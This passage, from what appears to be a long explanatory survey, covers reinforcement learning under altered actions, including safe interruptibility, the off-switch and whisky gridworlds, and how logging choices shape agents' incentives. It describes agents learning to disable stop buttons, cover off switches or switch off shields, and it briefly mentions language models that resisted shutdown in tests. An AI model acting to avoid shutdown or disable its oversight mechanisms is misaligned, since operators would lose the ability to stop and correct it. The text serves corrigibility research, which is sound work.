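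Reward maximisation allows both incentives, the empirical policy value allows only the state incentive, and Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value allow neither. In an experiment with simulated oversight, all four algorithms behaved as predicted.

One can see the incentives in the parcel robot by retraining it with different success rates for lifting with a damaged arm, keeping executed actions in the log:

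- Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa force the arm and command lifts at every success rate above zero. Nothing about the fault changes their behaviour.
- Empirical Sarsa carries carefully until the success rate passes 60%, and then starts forcing the arm. With a damaged arm, it commands lifts at every rate.
- A reward maximiser that trains with some damaged starts also switches from carrying to forcing at 60%. In the damaged state, it switches from pushing to lifting at 40%.

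The agent has a state incentive if its choice changes in the intact state, and a policy incentive if its choice changes in the damaged state. *Discovering Agents* represents the same kind of dependence as an arrow from the override mechanism to the agent's decision rule, and notes that ignoring the mechanism is generally suboptimal. When the override comes from a human, some loss of reward may be worth accepting.

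The word "adversarial" describes overseers better than motors. Engineers want a robot to avoid breaking its arm and to work around a weak joint, but the same incentives could lead it to resist an operator.

### A case where the empirical objective has no solution

The empirical objective is circular, because the values depend on the policy and the policy depends on the values. In the parcel example, there is still a policy that is consistent with the values it produces. Langlois and Everitt give an example where no such policy exists, based on the environment that replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy chooses action 3 with certainty.

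There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.9. Action 1 earns 2 and ends the episode, action 2 earns −2 and ends it, and action 3 earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action 2 is always worse than action 1, so a greedy policy can only use actions 1 and 3. Let p be the probability that it chooses action 3.

If p is below 1, nothing alters the agent's actions, and the value of action 3 satisfies

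Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 [ 2(1 − p) + p Q(3) ]

which gives

Q(3) = (2.8 − 1.8p) / (1 − 0.9p)

This is 2.8 when p is 0 and rises towards 10 as p approaches 1. While p is below 1, it exceeds the 2 that action 1 earns, so a greedy policy must choose action 3 with certainty. (The formula in the paper's appendix differs because of an algebra slip, but it supports the same conclusion.) If p equals 1, however, the environment replaces the next action with action 2. The value of action 3 is then 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, which makes action 1 the greedy choice, so no policy is greedy for its own values.

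The convergence theorem doesn't help here, and ordinary training could hide the problem. With 10% random exploration, the policy never chooses action 3 with certainty, so the environment never replaces it. Action 3 settles at a value of 6.25 and looks clearly best. When the engineer switches off exploration for deployment, the environment executes action 2 instead and the agent gets −2.

Reward maximisation has a milder problem, which is that there is no best policy. A policy that chooses action 3 with probability 0.99 and action 1 otherwise has an expected return of about 9.3. The return approaches 10 as that probability approaches 1, but drops to −2 when the probability is exactly 1. A black-box search can still find very good policies.

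*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a related class of problems, in which the environment's behaviour can depend directly on the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. They proved that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. Unlike in the example above, a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but some learners normally fail to converge.

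More recent work has not removed this limit on value-based learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the limit as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests an agent that plans for the worst case within a range of possible environments. The implementation covers only small problems in which the state does not change. These difficulties matter more for supervisors and automated checks than for ordinary mechanical faults, because a worn gear does not react to the robot's whole policy.

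### The inverting bandit

A small experiment in the appendix of Langlois and Everitt separates learning from reward maximisation even more sharply. In their inverting bandit, the agent chooses once among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1. The environment then favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely:

P_A(a | π) = exp(−3π(a)) / Σ exp(−3π(a′))

The denominator sums over all three actions. If the policy always chooses the best action, the environment executes it only about 2% of the time and each of the other two about 49% of the time.

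Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times. The table gives the average final policies and the rewards they really earn.

| Algorithm | Probability of the action worth 1 | Probability of the action worth 0 | Probability of the action worth −1 | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.46 |
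| UH-CMA-ES | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| REINFORCE | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.54 |

The value-based learners all learn correctly that the action worth 1 is the best one to execute. They therefore select it, but selecting it almost guarantees that a different action is executed. Empirical Sarsa does no better than the others because the alteration can affect its values only through a later action, and the episode has only one step.

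UH-CMA-ES puts a third of its probability on the middle action, which makes the environment avoid that action as well as the worst one. This does better than choosing the worst action every time, which would earn only 0.46.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, holds no action values and raises the probability of recorded actions according to the return that followed them. It did worse than the value-based learners, although textbooks present it as gradient ascent on the expected return, which might suggest that it would behave like evolution strategies. Langlois and Everitt state that its behaviour differs from that of every other algorithm they analysed, and they left a precise account to future work.

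REINFORCE is derived for environments that respond to the agent's actions, but this environment responds to the policy's action probabilities. Once the policy is fixed, the action drawn from it has no influence on what the environment executes. Logging commands would not fix the problem, because the log would contain no information about which command is better. Evolution strategies avoid the problem because they change the probabilities themselves and measure the result.

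### What today's policy-gradient methods optimise

Much current robot learning uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE. PPO collects experience with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than the average for that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

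There is a good argument that PPO approximates reward maximisation when the fault is mechanical and the log records commanded actions. The fault is then part of the transitions, so the basic policy gradient points in the direction that increases the return the robot actually earns. The state values are learned from real rewards, so they reflect the reward lost to later failures. PPO therefore has an incentive both to protect the robot's arm and to push when lifting fails. It can learn to do both, though like evolution strategies it may stop at a local optimum.

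A policy-gradient update can go wrong if the log records executed actions instead of commanded ones. Suppose the damaged parcel robot currently commands a lift with probability 0.8, a push with 0.1 and a drop with 0.1, and earns 1.2 on average. It commands a lift, but the parcel drops and the reward is 0, so the advantage is −1.2. If the log records "lift", the update makes lifting less likely. If the log records "drop", the update makes dropping less likely and lifting more likely, even though the lift has just failed.

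On average, a standard policy-gradient step from this starting point moves the robot from lifting towards pushing if the log records commanded actions, but towards even more lifting if it records executed ones. A robot that starts with equal probabilities of lifting and pushing moves towards pushing with either log. The error is therefore most serious for a robot that relied heavily on lifting before the fault. Its state values still reflect the low rewards it actually gets with a damaged arm, so it would avoid forcing the arm but handle damage badly, much like Empirical Sarsa.

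Recent research on this question mostly concerns safety filters, whose designers know exactly how commands become executed actions. For stochastic policies, Markgraf and colleagues base the gradient on the probability of the commanded action, even when they treat the filter as part of the policy. Executed actions pile up on the edge of the safe region, and their probability generally has no simple formula. An earlier proof shows that using the commanded action's probability still gives an unbiased gradient. But Markgraf and colleagues restrict their theory to algorithms that follow directly from the policy gradient theorem, and they explicitly exclude PPO.

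*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner works with its own commands. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards then also converges on the filtered MDP. If the filter blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one, the best policy for the filtered environment achieves as much reward as the best safe policy.

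The convergence part of that argument also applies to a fixed mechanical fault, since it needs only a constant relation between commands and their results. The guarantee of equal performance does not apply, because a broken motor also worsens the results of good commands. The theorem does not establish that PPO converges, because it only preserves whatever convergence guarantee an algorithm already has, and PPO with a large neural network may have none.

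*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the commanded-action approach with PPO itself. The policy proposes an action, a learned filter alters it, and PPO updates the policy using the probability of the proposed action and the return from the altered one. In a simulated walking task, a humanoid with 29 controllable joints reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return it earned without a filter. This is encouraging evidence that PPO can learn to control a complex body when its actions are altered. The researchers also prove that the method finds the best safe policy, but the proof assumes a perfect filter and a policy search that finds the global optimum, and they say it does not cover the controller they deployed.

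Soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm for robots, learns action values as well as a policy, so its behaviour depends on more than which action is logged. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a critic trained on executed actions estimates the value of the filtered policy, which parallels Proposition 4. This holds only if the next action in the critic's target also passes through the filter. If the code takes that action straight from the policy, the target becomes the virtual policy value, and the critic no longer accounts for later alterations.

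Unlike with a software filter, engineers cannot compute how an unknown gearbox fault would change a hypothetical next action. A SAC agent that logs executed movements and draws its next action from its own policy would therefore tend to ignore the fault, as Virtual Sarsa does. Logging commands instead avoids this problem. Even for filters, the Koopman paper does not claim that SAC's updates are guaranteed to improve the policy among the actions the filter allows.

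It is not yet known which objective PPO approximates in a general modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP). The argument that PPO maximises reward is strong when the training log records the agent's commands and the fault depends only on the command. That argument fails when the alteration depends on the policy's probabilities or on what the agent would do in other states. No one has yet proved theorems for PPO like those for Q-learning and Sarsa.

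## Avoiding self-damage and accepting shutdown

A robot should allow for the chance that it will break its own arm, but it should learn its task as if no operator would ever stop it. Both requirements concern events that replace the robot's chosen action with a different one, whether the cause is a worn motor or a stop button. Leike and colleagues built a separate gridworld to test each requirement, and an agent can pass one test for the same reason it fails the other.

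### Whisky and gold

In the whisky-and-gold gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the gold and 5 for drinking the whisky, and it loses 1 point per step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the gold or after 100 steps. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it picks nine out of ten later moves at random, and the best plan is to walk around the whisky.

Leike and colleagues used Rainbow as the Q-learning agent in this test. Rainbow extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. Rainbow drank the whisky, but the same program with a Sarsa update avoided it. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, so the results cover only training that went reasonably well.

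The Q-learning and Sarsa versions both spent time wandering around drunk, but they learned different values for drinking. A drunk agent still steps towards the gold now and then, which is enough for Q-learning to estimate the value of such a step. Because the Q-learning update uses a max, it calculates this value as if every later step will be as good. The Sarsa update includes the random moves, so the long delay before the gold lowers the value of drinking.

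This difference depends on a training setting. Rainbow normally uses multi-step returns, which add up several observed rewards before turning to the value estimates. The target for three steps is:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a)

Leike and colleagues used one-step returns instead, because with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky even with the Q-learning update.

To see why, suppose the gold lies eight squares beyond the flask in a long corridor, and walking around the flask takes two extra steps. (The example ignores discounting and any exploration before the drink.) With one-step returns, the agent learns that it could still reach the gold eight steps after drinking. Drinking therefore looks 7 points better than walking around, because the whisky gives 5 points and the shorter route saves 2. With three-step returns, each target includes moves the drunk agent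 actually made, and its random moves bring it no closer to the gold on average. The estimated time to the gold rises from 8 steps to about 20, so drinking now looks about 5 points worse.

The real average would be about 80 steps if the episode had no time limit, so three-step returns correct only part of the error. If the flask were worth 20 points, the same agent would drink it and lose far more than it gained.

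### The off-switch gridworld

The off-switch gridworld represents a warehouse. An agent that gets stuck still loses 1 point per step until the episode ends, so with a 50% chance of interruption, taking the detour to the button gives a higher score on average.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route via the button takes 14. An agent that doesn't press the button earns −100 in episodes where it gets stuck and 40 in the others, for an average of −30. An agent that presses it earns 36 every time, so the reward strongly favours pressing. The hidden performance score is meant to favour an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruption. It counts only episodes without an interruption, where pressing the button wastes 4 steps.

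A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm, learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, but this result depended on a small code change that made it learn from the action the environment executed rather than the one the agent chose. During an interruption, the agent may choose "left" while the environment executes "up", which leaves the agent where it is. If Rainbow had learned from "left", it would have found that moving left from that square often fails, and the button would have become worth pressing.

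### What safe interruptibility requires

A proof in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had predicted Rainbow's indifference a year earlier. The paper is about how to stop human interventions from distorting what an agent learns. In its example, a robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it learns that going outside earns only 0.5 on average, so it stays indoors, even though its owner would rather it fetched the boxes outside.

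Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, so that the environment stays the same. The agent then follows this policy:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "stop moving". I(s) is the strength of the call for interruption in state s, from 0 to 1, and θ is the probability that such a call takes effect.

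A policy π is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise to 1 over time while π still approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions. The strong version requires the gap in value between π and that best policy to disappear, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over time. The override enforces obedience, so the definition concerns what the agent would do if the interruptions stopped.

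For Q-learning, the proof has two steps. Because of the max in the update, the values converge to those of the uninterrupted task, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The remaining step is to show that interruptions leave enough room for exploration. Orseau and Armstrong let the exploration rate fall as c/√n and let θ rise as 1 − c′/√n, where n counts visits to the state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With m possible actions, the probability of trying a given action on the nth visit is then at least

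(1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/(mn)

The sum of 1/n over all visits is infinite, and this guarantees that the agent tries the action infinitely often.

The guarantee makes interruptions less reliable. With c′ = 1, an interruption still has a one-in-ten chance of failing on the hundredth visit to a state, and a one-in-a-hundred chance on the ten-thousandth. That is too unreliable for an emergency stop button. The schedule for θ covers the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt the agent at every step, so θ could probably rise faster in real systems. Orseau and Armstrong left open how much faster it could rise without losing the guarantee.

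Ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible, as a task with two states shows. The discount factor is 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay there, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state, it can earn 1 again, but an interruption may force it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying forever is worth 1.8, so moving is best. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns these lower values and stays in the first state, where it is not interrupted.

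The repaired version, Safe Sarsa, updates its values using a next action sampled from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Its values therefore converge to those of the uninterrupted task.

Orseau and Armstrong also described an idealised agent that is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real machine could run it, but it shows that a learner can be highly capable without resisting interruption. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether methods that search directly for good policies could be made safely interruptible, and the A2C result in the off-switch gridworld suggests that these methods are not safely interruptible by default.

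### Interruptions that Q-learning does not ignore

The proof covers interruptions that change only the agent's action. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a gridworld in which a Q-learning agent did learn to disable its stop button. The agent earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere, in trials of 1,000 steps. A simulated human regularly pressed the button and steered the agent away from the goal.

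Without interruptions, the agent earned 9,967 points per trial. When button presses interrupted it only after training, it earned 5,655 and never touched the button. When the presses happened during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the goal, which earned 9,945. It probably learned this because each press appeared in its training data as a change of position that it had not caused. A loss of this kind is part of the transitions, so taking the max over next actions does not remove it.

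Riedl and Harrison proposed feeding the agent simulated sensor data during an interruption, so that it keeps collecting simulated reward while a human moves the real machine. This worked in their gridworld, but it needs a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality and a careful return to the real world. In a variant with a different button position and different rewards, the agent disabled the button every time if its return was abrupt.

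With several agents, an accurate log of one agent's own actions may not be enough either. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars down, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it learned from the interruptions of Adam's car, which looked like ordinary traffic in its data.

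El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Q-learners that record only their own actions can fail in this way. They also proved that, if the agents explore enough, a simple fix works: whenever any agent is interrupted, every agent receives a signal and discards that step from its data. The fix is valid because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on the step's outcome. Discarding steps because of their outcome would bias the data. For example, if an engineer deleted the parcel robot's failed lifts as "interrupted", the robot would overvalue lifting, just as it does when the log holds executed actions.

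### The same algorithms on both tests

In 2021, Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on the off-switch and whisky gridworlds. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa passed only the off-switch test, and Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies passed only the whisky test.

They had changed both environments. Their whisky grid is 4 squares wide and 2 high, while the original is 6 by 3. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold. In the off-switch grid, they added a square that holds an interrupted agent, so that the chance of an interruption no longer depends on earlier steps.

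The paper is inconsistent about the size of the experiment. The number of training steps is 10⁸ in the caption of the results table but 10⁷ in the appendix, and the number of runs is 10 per agent in the appendix but 15 in the captions of the learning curves. According to the appendix, all 10 runs of each agent ended with the same behaviour, but according to the caption for the off-switch curves, individual Virtual Sarsa runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute the switching to the fixed learning rate they used in that test. The Virtual Sarsa result on the off switch is therefore the least certain of the eight results, although the convergence theorem supports it.

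Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignore changes to their actions, so they have no incentive to avoid either a drink that will ruin their later moves or an operator who might stop them. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies take the later loss of control into account in both cases. More training would not teach any of them to avoid the drink and also accept being stopped, because the data doesn't show which losses of control the designer wants the agent to avoid.

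### Splitting the log

A designer can add that information through the log by recording the commanded action when there is a fault and the executed action when there is an interruption. Q-learning then plans around faults and ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt point out that an algorithm could pass both tests this way, but they report no experiment that combines the two kinds of record.

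To check this with the parcel robot, suppose an operator stops half of its attempts to carry the parcel carefully. A stop gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. The robot can also cover the stop button first, for a reward of −1, and then carry the parcel without interruption. The operator does not intervene when the robot forces its arm or works with a damaged one. Everything else is as before, and the robot uses Q-learning.

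| What the log records | Value of carrying | Value of forcing the arm | Value of covering the button | What the robot does | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executed actions only | 8 | 12 | 11 | Forces its arm, then tries to lift | 3 |
| Commanded actions only | 4 | 6 | 7 | Covers the button, then carries | 7 |
| Commanded for faults, executed for interruptions | 8 | 6 | 7 | Carries and accepts being stopped | 4 |

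Only the split log produces the behaviour the designer wants. The robot looks after its arm, leaves the button alone, and would push the parcel if an accident damaged the arm.

Because it accepts interruption, the robot also earns 3 points less than the one that covers the button. A designer who judged the robots by reward alone would therefore choose the wrong log. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls the performance lost to such safety measures a safety tax, and argues that one should know how much agents really resist shutdown before deciding to accept that loss.

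### What the designer must know at each override

The logging code should record the commanded action, the executed action, and the cause of the difference at every override. A robot's software usually has the commanded action and can often measure the executed one. The cause is harder to establish, because a joint may stop moving when it jams or when a safety controller holds it still.

In the parcel example, wrongly logging interruptions as faults does much more harm than logging faults as interruptions. If a share k of the interruptions is logged as faults, the log contains k failed carries for every successful one, and the value of carrying settles at 8/(1 + k). Once k exceeds one in seven, that value drops below 7 and the robot starts covering the button. By contrast, the robot would prefer lifting to pushing only if more than five in six failed lifts were logged as interruptions, and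 it would begin to force its arm only at about 93%.

The robot is so sensitive to mislabelled interruptions because it loses only 1 point for covering the button. If the penalty were 3 points, the robot would tolerate errors in up to a third of interruptions. Above that rate, it would leave the button alone and avoid interruption by damaging itself, because the operator never intervenes when it forces its arm.

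In the original whisky gridworld, the drunken moves are the agent's own exploration, so the commanded and executed actions are the same. To use the split log there, the code would have to record the move the agent would have made at its normal exploration rate and treat the extra randomness as a fault.

### Where the split log fails

Some overrides involve both a fault and an interruption, as when a controller cuts the power because a worn joint has overheated. If the designer logs the cut as a fault, the robot learns to spare the joint but also gains a reason to disable the controller. If the designer logs it as an interruption, the robot learns neither to spare the joint nor to disable the controller. Neither label teaches the robot to spare the joint while leaving the controller alone, so the designer would need to tell it about the heat in some other way, such as a separate penalty.

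Other interruptions involve no action by the robot. When a human carries the warehouse robot indoors, its location changes without an executed action to log. Riedl and Harrison's agent learned to disable its button under similar conditions. Discarding the interrupted steps may help, but the trip back to work will still reduce the robot's reward.

The method also works only if interruptions sometimes fail or do not happen. If the operator stops every attempt to carry the parcel, the agent never carries it, and the entry for carrying keeps its arbitrary starting value. Recording commands still can't capture faults that depend on how the policy behaves in other states.

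The choice of algorithm also matters. Changing the log has no effect on evolution strategies, and Sarsa needs both the split log and the Safe Sarsa rule for interruptions. A2C and PPO estimate how good an action was from the rewards of several later steps, which include any points lost during an interruption. Multi-step Rainbow has a milder form of this weakness, because the three-step returns it used to learn to avoid the whisky would also bring part of the loss from an interruption into its estimates.

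Finally, an agent that ignores interruptions doesn't learn to avoid the actions that caused them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents that had trained with a shield, a program that blocks risky actions. Agents that learned only from the actions the shield allowed never learned the safety constraints, and once the researchers removed the shield, they broke the constraints more often than agents that had trained without one. Agents learned better when they also trained on each blocked action, with a reward of −100. But such a penalty lowers the agent's reward when the shield intervenes, so the agent would have a reason to switch off the shield if it could.

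### Interruption in current practice

Shield designers still differ on whether to log the action an agent proposes or the one the shield executes instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the critic should learn from the executed action. In the soft actor-critic experiments in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield replaces an unsafe action with a fallback, but the agent's memory stores the original proposal. Either choice can be reasonable if the agent cannot disable the shield. For an agent that could reach its own off switch, the choice would also affect whether it learns to use the switch.

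Researchers still use the two gridworlds. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) includes both in a set of five environments where agents must discover the dangers through experience. The agents receive a description of the whisky as an "item" worth 5 points, with no mention of the loss of control. This tests whether an agent can recognise an undescribed hazard, which is harder than comparing update rules on a known one.

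Some leading language models have also resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad thinks the evidence is too limited to show that future systems would do so when the consequences are catastrophic.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, using mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. This protects the mechanisms, but it does not determine what an agent learns from each interruption. The warehouse robot can still learn to avoid shutdowns by staying indoors, even though it has no way to tamper with its shutdown mechanism.

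## What staying undamaged is worth to the agent

The learners that protected the parcel robot's arm needed no penalty for breaking it, because their estimates included the reward they would lose. Such an agent's caution depends on how far ahead it counts future rewards and on what its training data contain about operating after the damage.

### The cost of a permanent fault

Suppose a working robot earns 1 per step for ever, and damage would cut this to 0.6. A constant reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), a sum that Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* use as an upper limit on the value of any policy. If the robot breaks now and the lower reward starts at the next step, it loses

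0.4γ + 0.4γ² + 0.4γ³ + … = 0.4γ / (1 − γ)

The discounted future loss from the damage is 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and 39.6 at γ = 0.99. If the damaging action also brings a one-off gain of 5, a robot with γ = 0.9 takes the action and one with γ = 0.99 avoids it. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.926, even though the fault and the rewards are the same.

When damage is uncertain, the agent multiplies the loss by the probability of damage. At γ = 0.99, a gain of 5 is worth taking if that probability is below about 13%.

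The discount applies per step, so the robot's control rate matters too. If the robot chooses 50 actions a second, a reward five seconds away counts for 8% of its value at γ = 0.99. A reward a minute away counts for practically nothing, so the robot has no reason to spare a bearing that will fail in an hour.

The 0.6 is a prediction of what the robot will earn after adapting to the damage. If it adapted badly and earned only 0.2, the loss at γ = 0.9 would double to 7.2, which is more than the gain of 5. An agent that adapts well therefore has less reason to avoid damage. Q-learning with executed actions in the log may underestimate the loss, even putting it at zero, because it may predict that the robot will go on earning 1 after the damage.

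The incentive to avoid damage also weakens as a robot deteriorates. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns a reward of 1 per step loses 99 if it is destroyed, and one that earns 0.6 loses 59.4. A robot that earns only 0.05 loses 4.95, so it would accept destruction for a gain of 5.

### How resets and time limits hide damage

These sums assume that the robot stays damaged forever. Most training instead uses short episodes, and a simulator normally starts each one with an intact body. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination happens when the agent reaches a final state, and the value after it is 0. Truncation happens when time runs out but the agent could have continued, so the learner should use its estimate of the last state's value. A racing agent that treats the end as termination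 optimises for that exact number of laps, and it can finish on ruined tyres without a penalty.

If a programmer treats a time limit as termination, damage costs only the reward that the robot loses in the remaining n steps:

0.4γ(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, this loss is 4.85 with 13 steps left and 5.20 with 14. A robot that knows how many steps remain would therefore refuse the gain of 5 for most of the episode and take it only in the last 13 steps. The same formula gives the reward lost to a fault that a mechanic repairs after n steps.

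*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a minimal example of this incentive. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. It can never leave the trap, and each later step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn this plan. Without that input, the best it can do is never jump.

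Something similar happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When trained using PPO in 300-step episodes, with the remaining time as an input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

For tasks that should go on indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues included the estimated value of the last state in the learning target even when an episode ended because time ran out. Trained this way in episodes of at most 300 steps, Hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In the example of the permanent fault, the value v of the damaged state would satisfy v = 0.6 + 0.99v, which gives v = 60, compared with 100 for the intact state. The learner could discover this difference even if no episode lasted more than 20 steps.

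*Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reported significant improvements from this correction on simulated walking robots. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains agents that a recovery controller can rescue, keeps the distinction by counting falls, but not time limits, as failures.

The correction works only if the last observation shows the damage. If it omits the arm's condition, the learner gives intact and damaged robots the same value at the time limit, so its estimates leave out any later loss from the damage.

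Returning a real robot to its starting position does not repair a damaged gearbox, so the next episode begins with a weaker robot. If the learner treats each episode as separate, nothing in its data connects the later low rewards to the action that caused the damage. Pardo and colleagues did not test damage that lasts across resets. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a paper on training a four-legged robot with an arm for work on the Moon, notes that a fall in the laboratory requires only a reset, whereas failures on a planetary mission are unrecoverable.

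### When breaking down ends the episode

An agent that loses a point per step can gain by breaking down early, even if there is a reward for reaching the goal. Suppose each step scores −1 and reaching the goal scores 50. An intact robot that needs 20 steps scores 30 in total, while a degraded robot that needs 80 steps scores −30. If the degraded robot can end the episode on its first step by toppling over, it scores −1 instead. Toppling over is the better choice whenever the goal is more than 51 steps away.

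If the designer adds 1 to the reward for every step, walking to the goal earns 50 and toppling over earns 0, so the degraded robot walks. The shift adds 80 points to the long episode and only 1 point to the short one, even though the goal, the fault and the difference in reward between any two steps stay the same. Any shift above 29/79, or about 0.37, reverses the choice.

With a larger shift, such as adding 2, each step earns 1, and a robot without a time limit can earn more by wandering forever than by finishing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains more generally that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if all possible paths from each state have the same length, because their returns all change equally. If the lengths vary, the best policy can change.

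In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy and does not change their ranking. But Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift, and that subtracting the average reward prevents this. At γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every reward would raise the values of the intact and damaged states from 100 and 60 to 1,100 and 1,060. The agent would then have to learn the same difference of 40 between much larger numbers.

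The constant is especially hard to control when the reward function comes from human judgements. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips, and the learner looks for rewards that give the preferred clip a higher total. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine whether a degraded robot should keep going or fall over. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to extend finished episodes with extra steps whose reward is always 0. This gives the learner a fixed zero to measure the other rewards against.

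Bonuses for progress can have a similar effect. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole episode these bonuses cancel, except for terms at the start and the end. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the end term can change the best policy, because it depends on where the episode stops. If Φ is the distance covered in metres and γ is 1, a robot that dives forward and breaks after ten metres keeps a bonus of 10. Setting Φ to 0 at the end of every episode removes this gain, but then all failed attempts from the same start receive the same total bonus.

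### What reward signs do in practice

Researchers have measured both kinds of error in imitation learning, where an agent learns a reward function from demonstrations. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with positive learned rewards failed their tasks and always ran to the time limit. In a task that could end in several ways, agents with negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

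A biased learner can perform well if its bias suits the task. *DERAIL* (2020) therefore includes two diagnostic tasks in which the agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the episode early. Every step earns a reward of 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so an agent that always tries to survive passes only the first.

Robot designers in 2026 often keep rewards at zero or above, so that falling can't increase a robot's total reward. On the four-legged Go1 robot, *SafeExplorer* raises any negative step reward to 0 and adds no penalty for falling in its main experiments. A robot that falls loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards. If a badly degraded robot already earns 0 per step, it loses no reward by falling.

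Non-negative rewards can also make a robot too cautious. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), policies trained from scratch on the hardest terrain, such as stepping stones and balance beams, tended to halt in front of an obstacle to avoid falling. The reward for matching the commanded speed was exponential, so it was always positive, and a robot that stood still could keep collecting a small reward.

Negative rewards cause particular trouble when a safety rule works by reducing future reward. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, a violation such as excessive joint torque multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the severity of the violation. Suppose a robot earns 1 for its task and loses 1.5 for energy use, for a total of −0.5 per step. A violation with δ = 0.5 changes this to −0.25, so the robot gets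 a higher return by breaking the rule. The paper avoids this by rewarding low energy use with exp(−ψ/μ), where ψ is the power used and μ sets the scale. This reward lies between 0 and 1, and every other reward is also zero or above, so the multiplier can never raise the return.

Even then, the robot will accept small violations if they bring in more reward than they remove. The multiplier prevents this only for violations with δ = 1, which remove all later reward.

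### Death as missing probability

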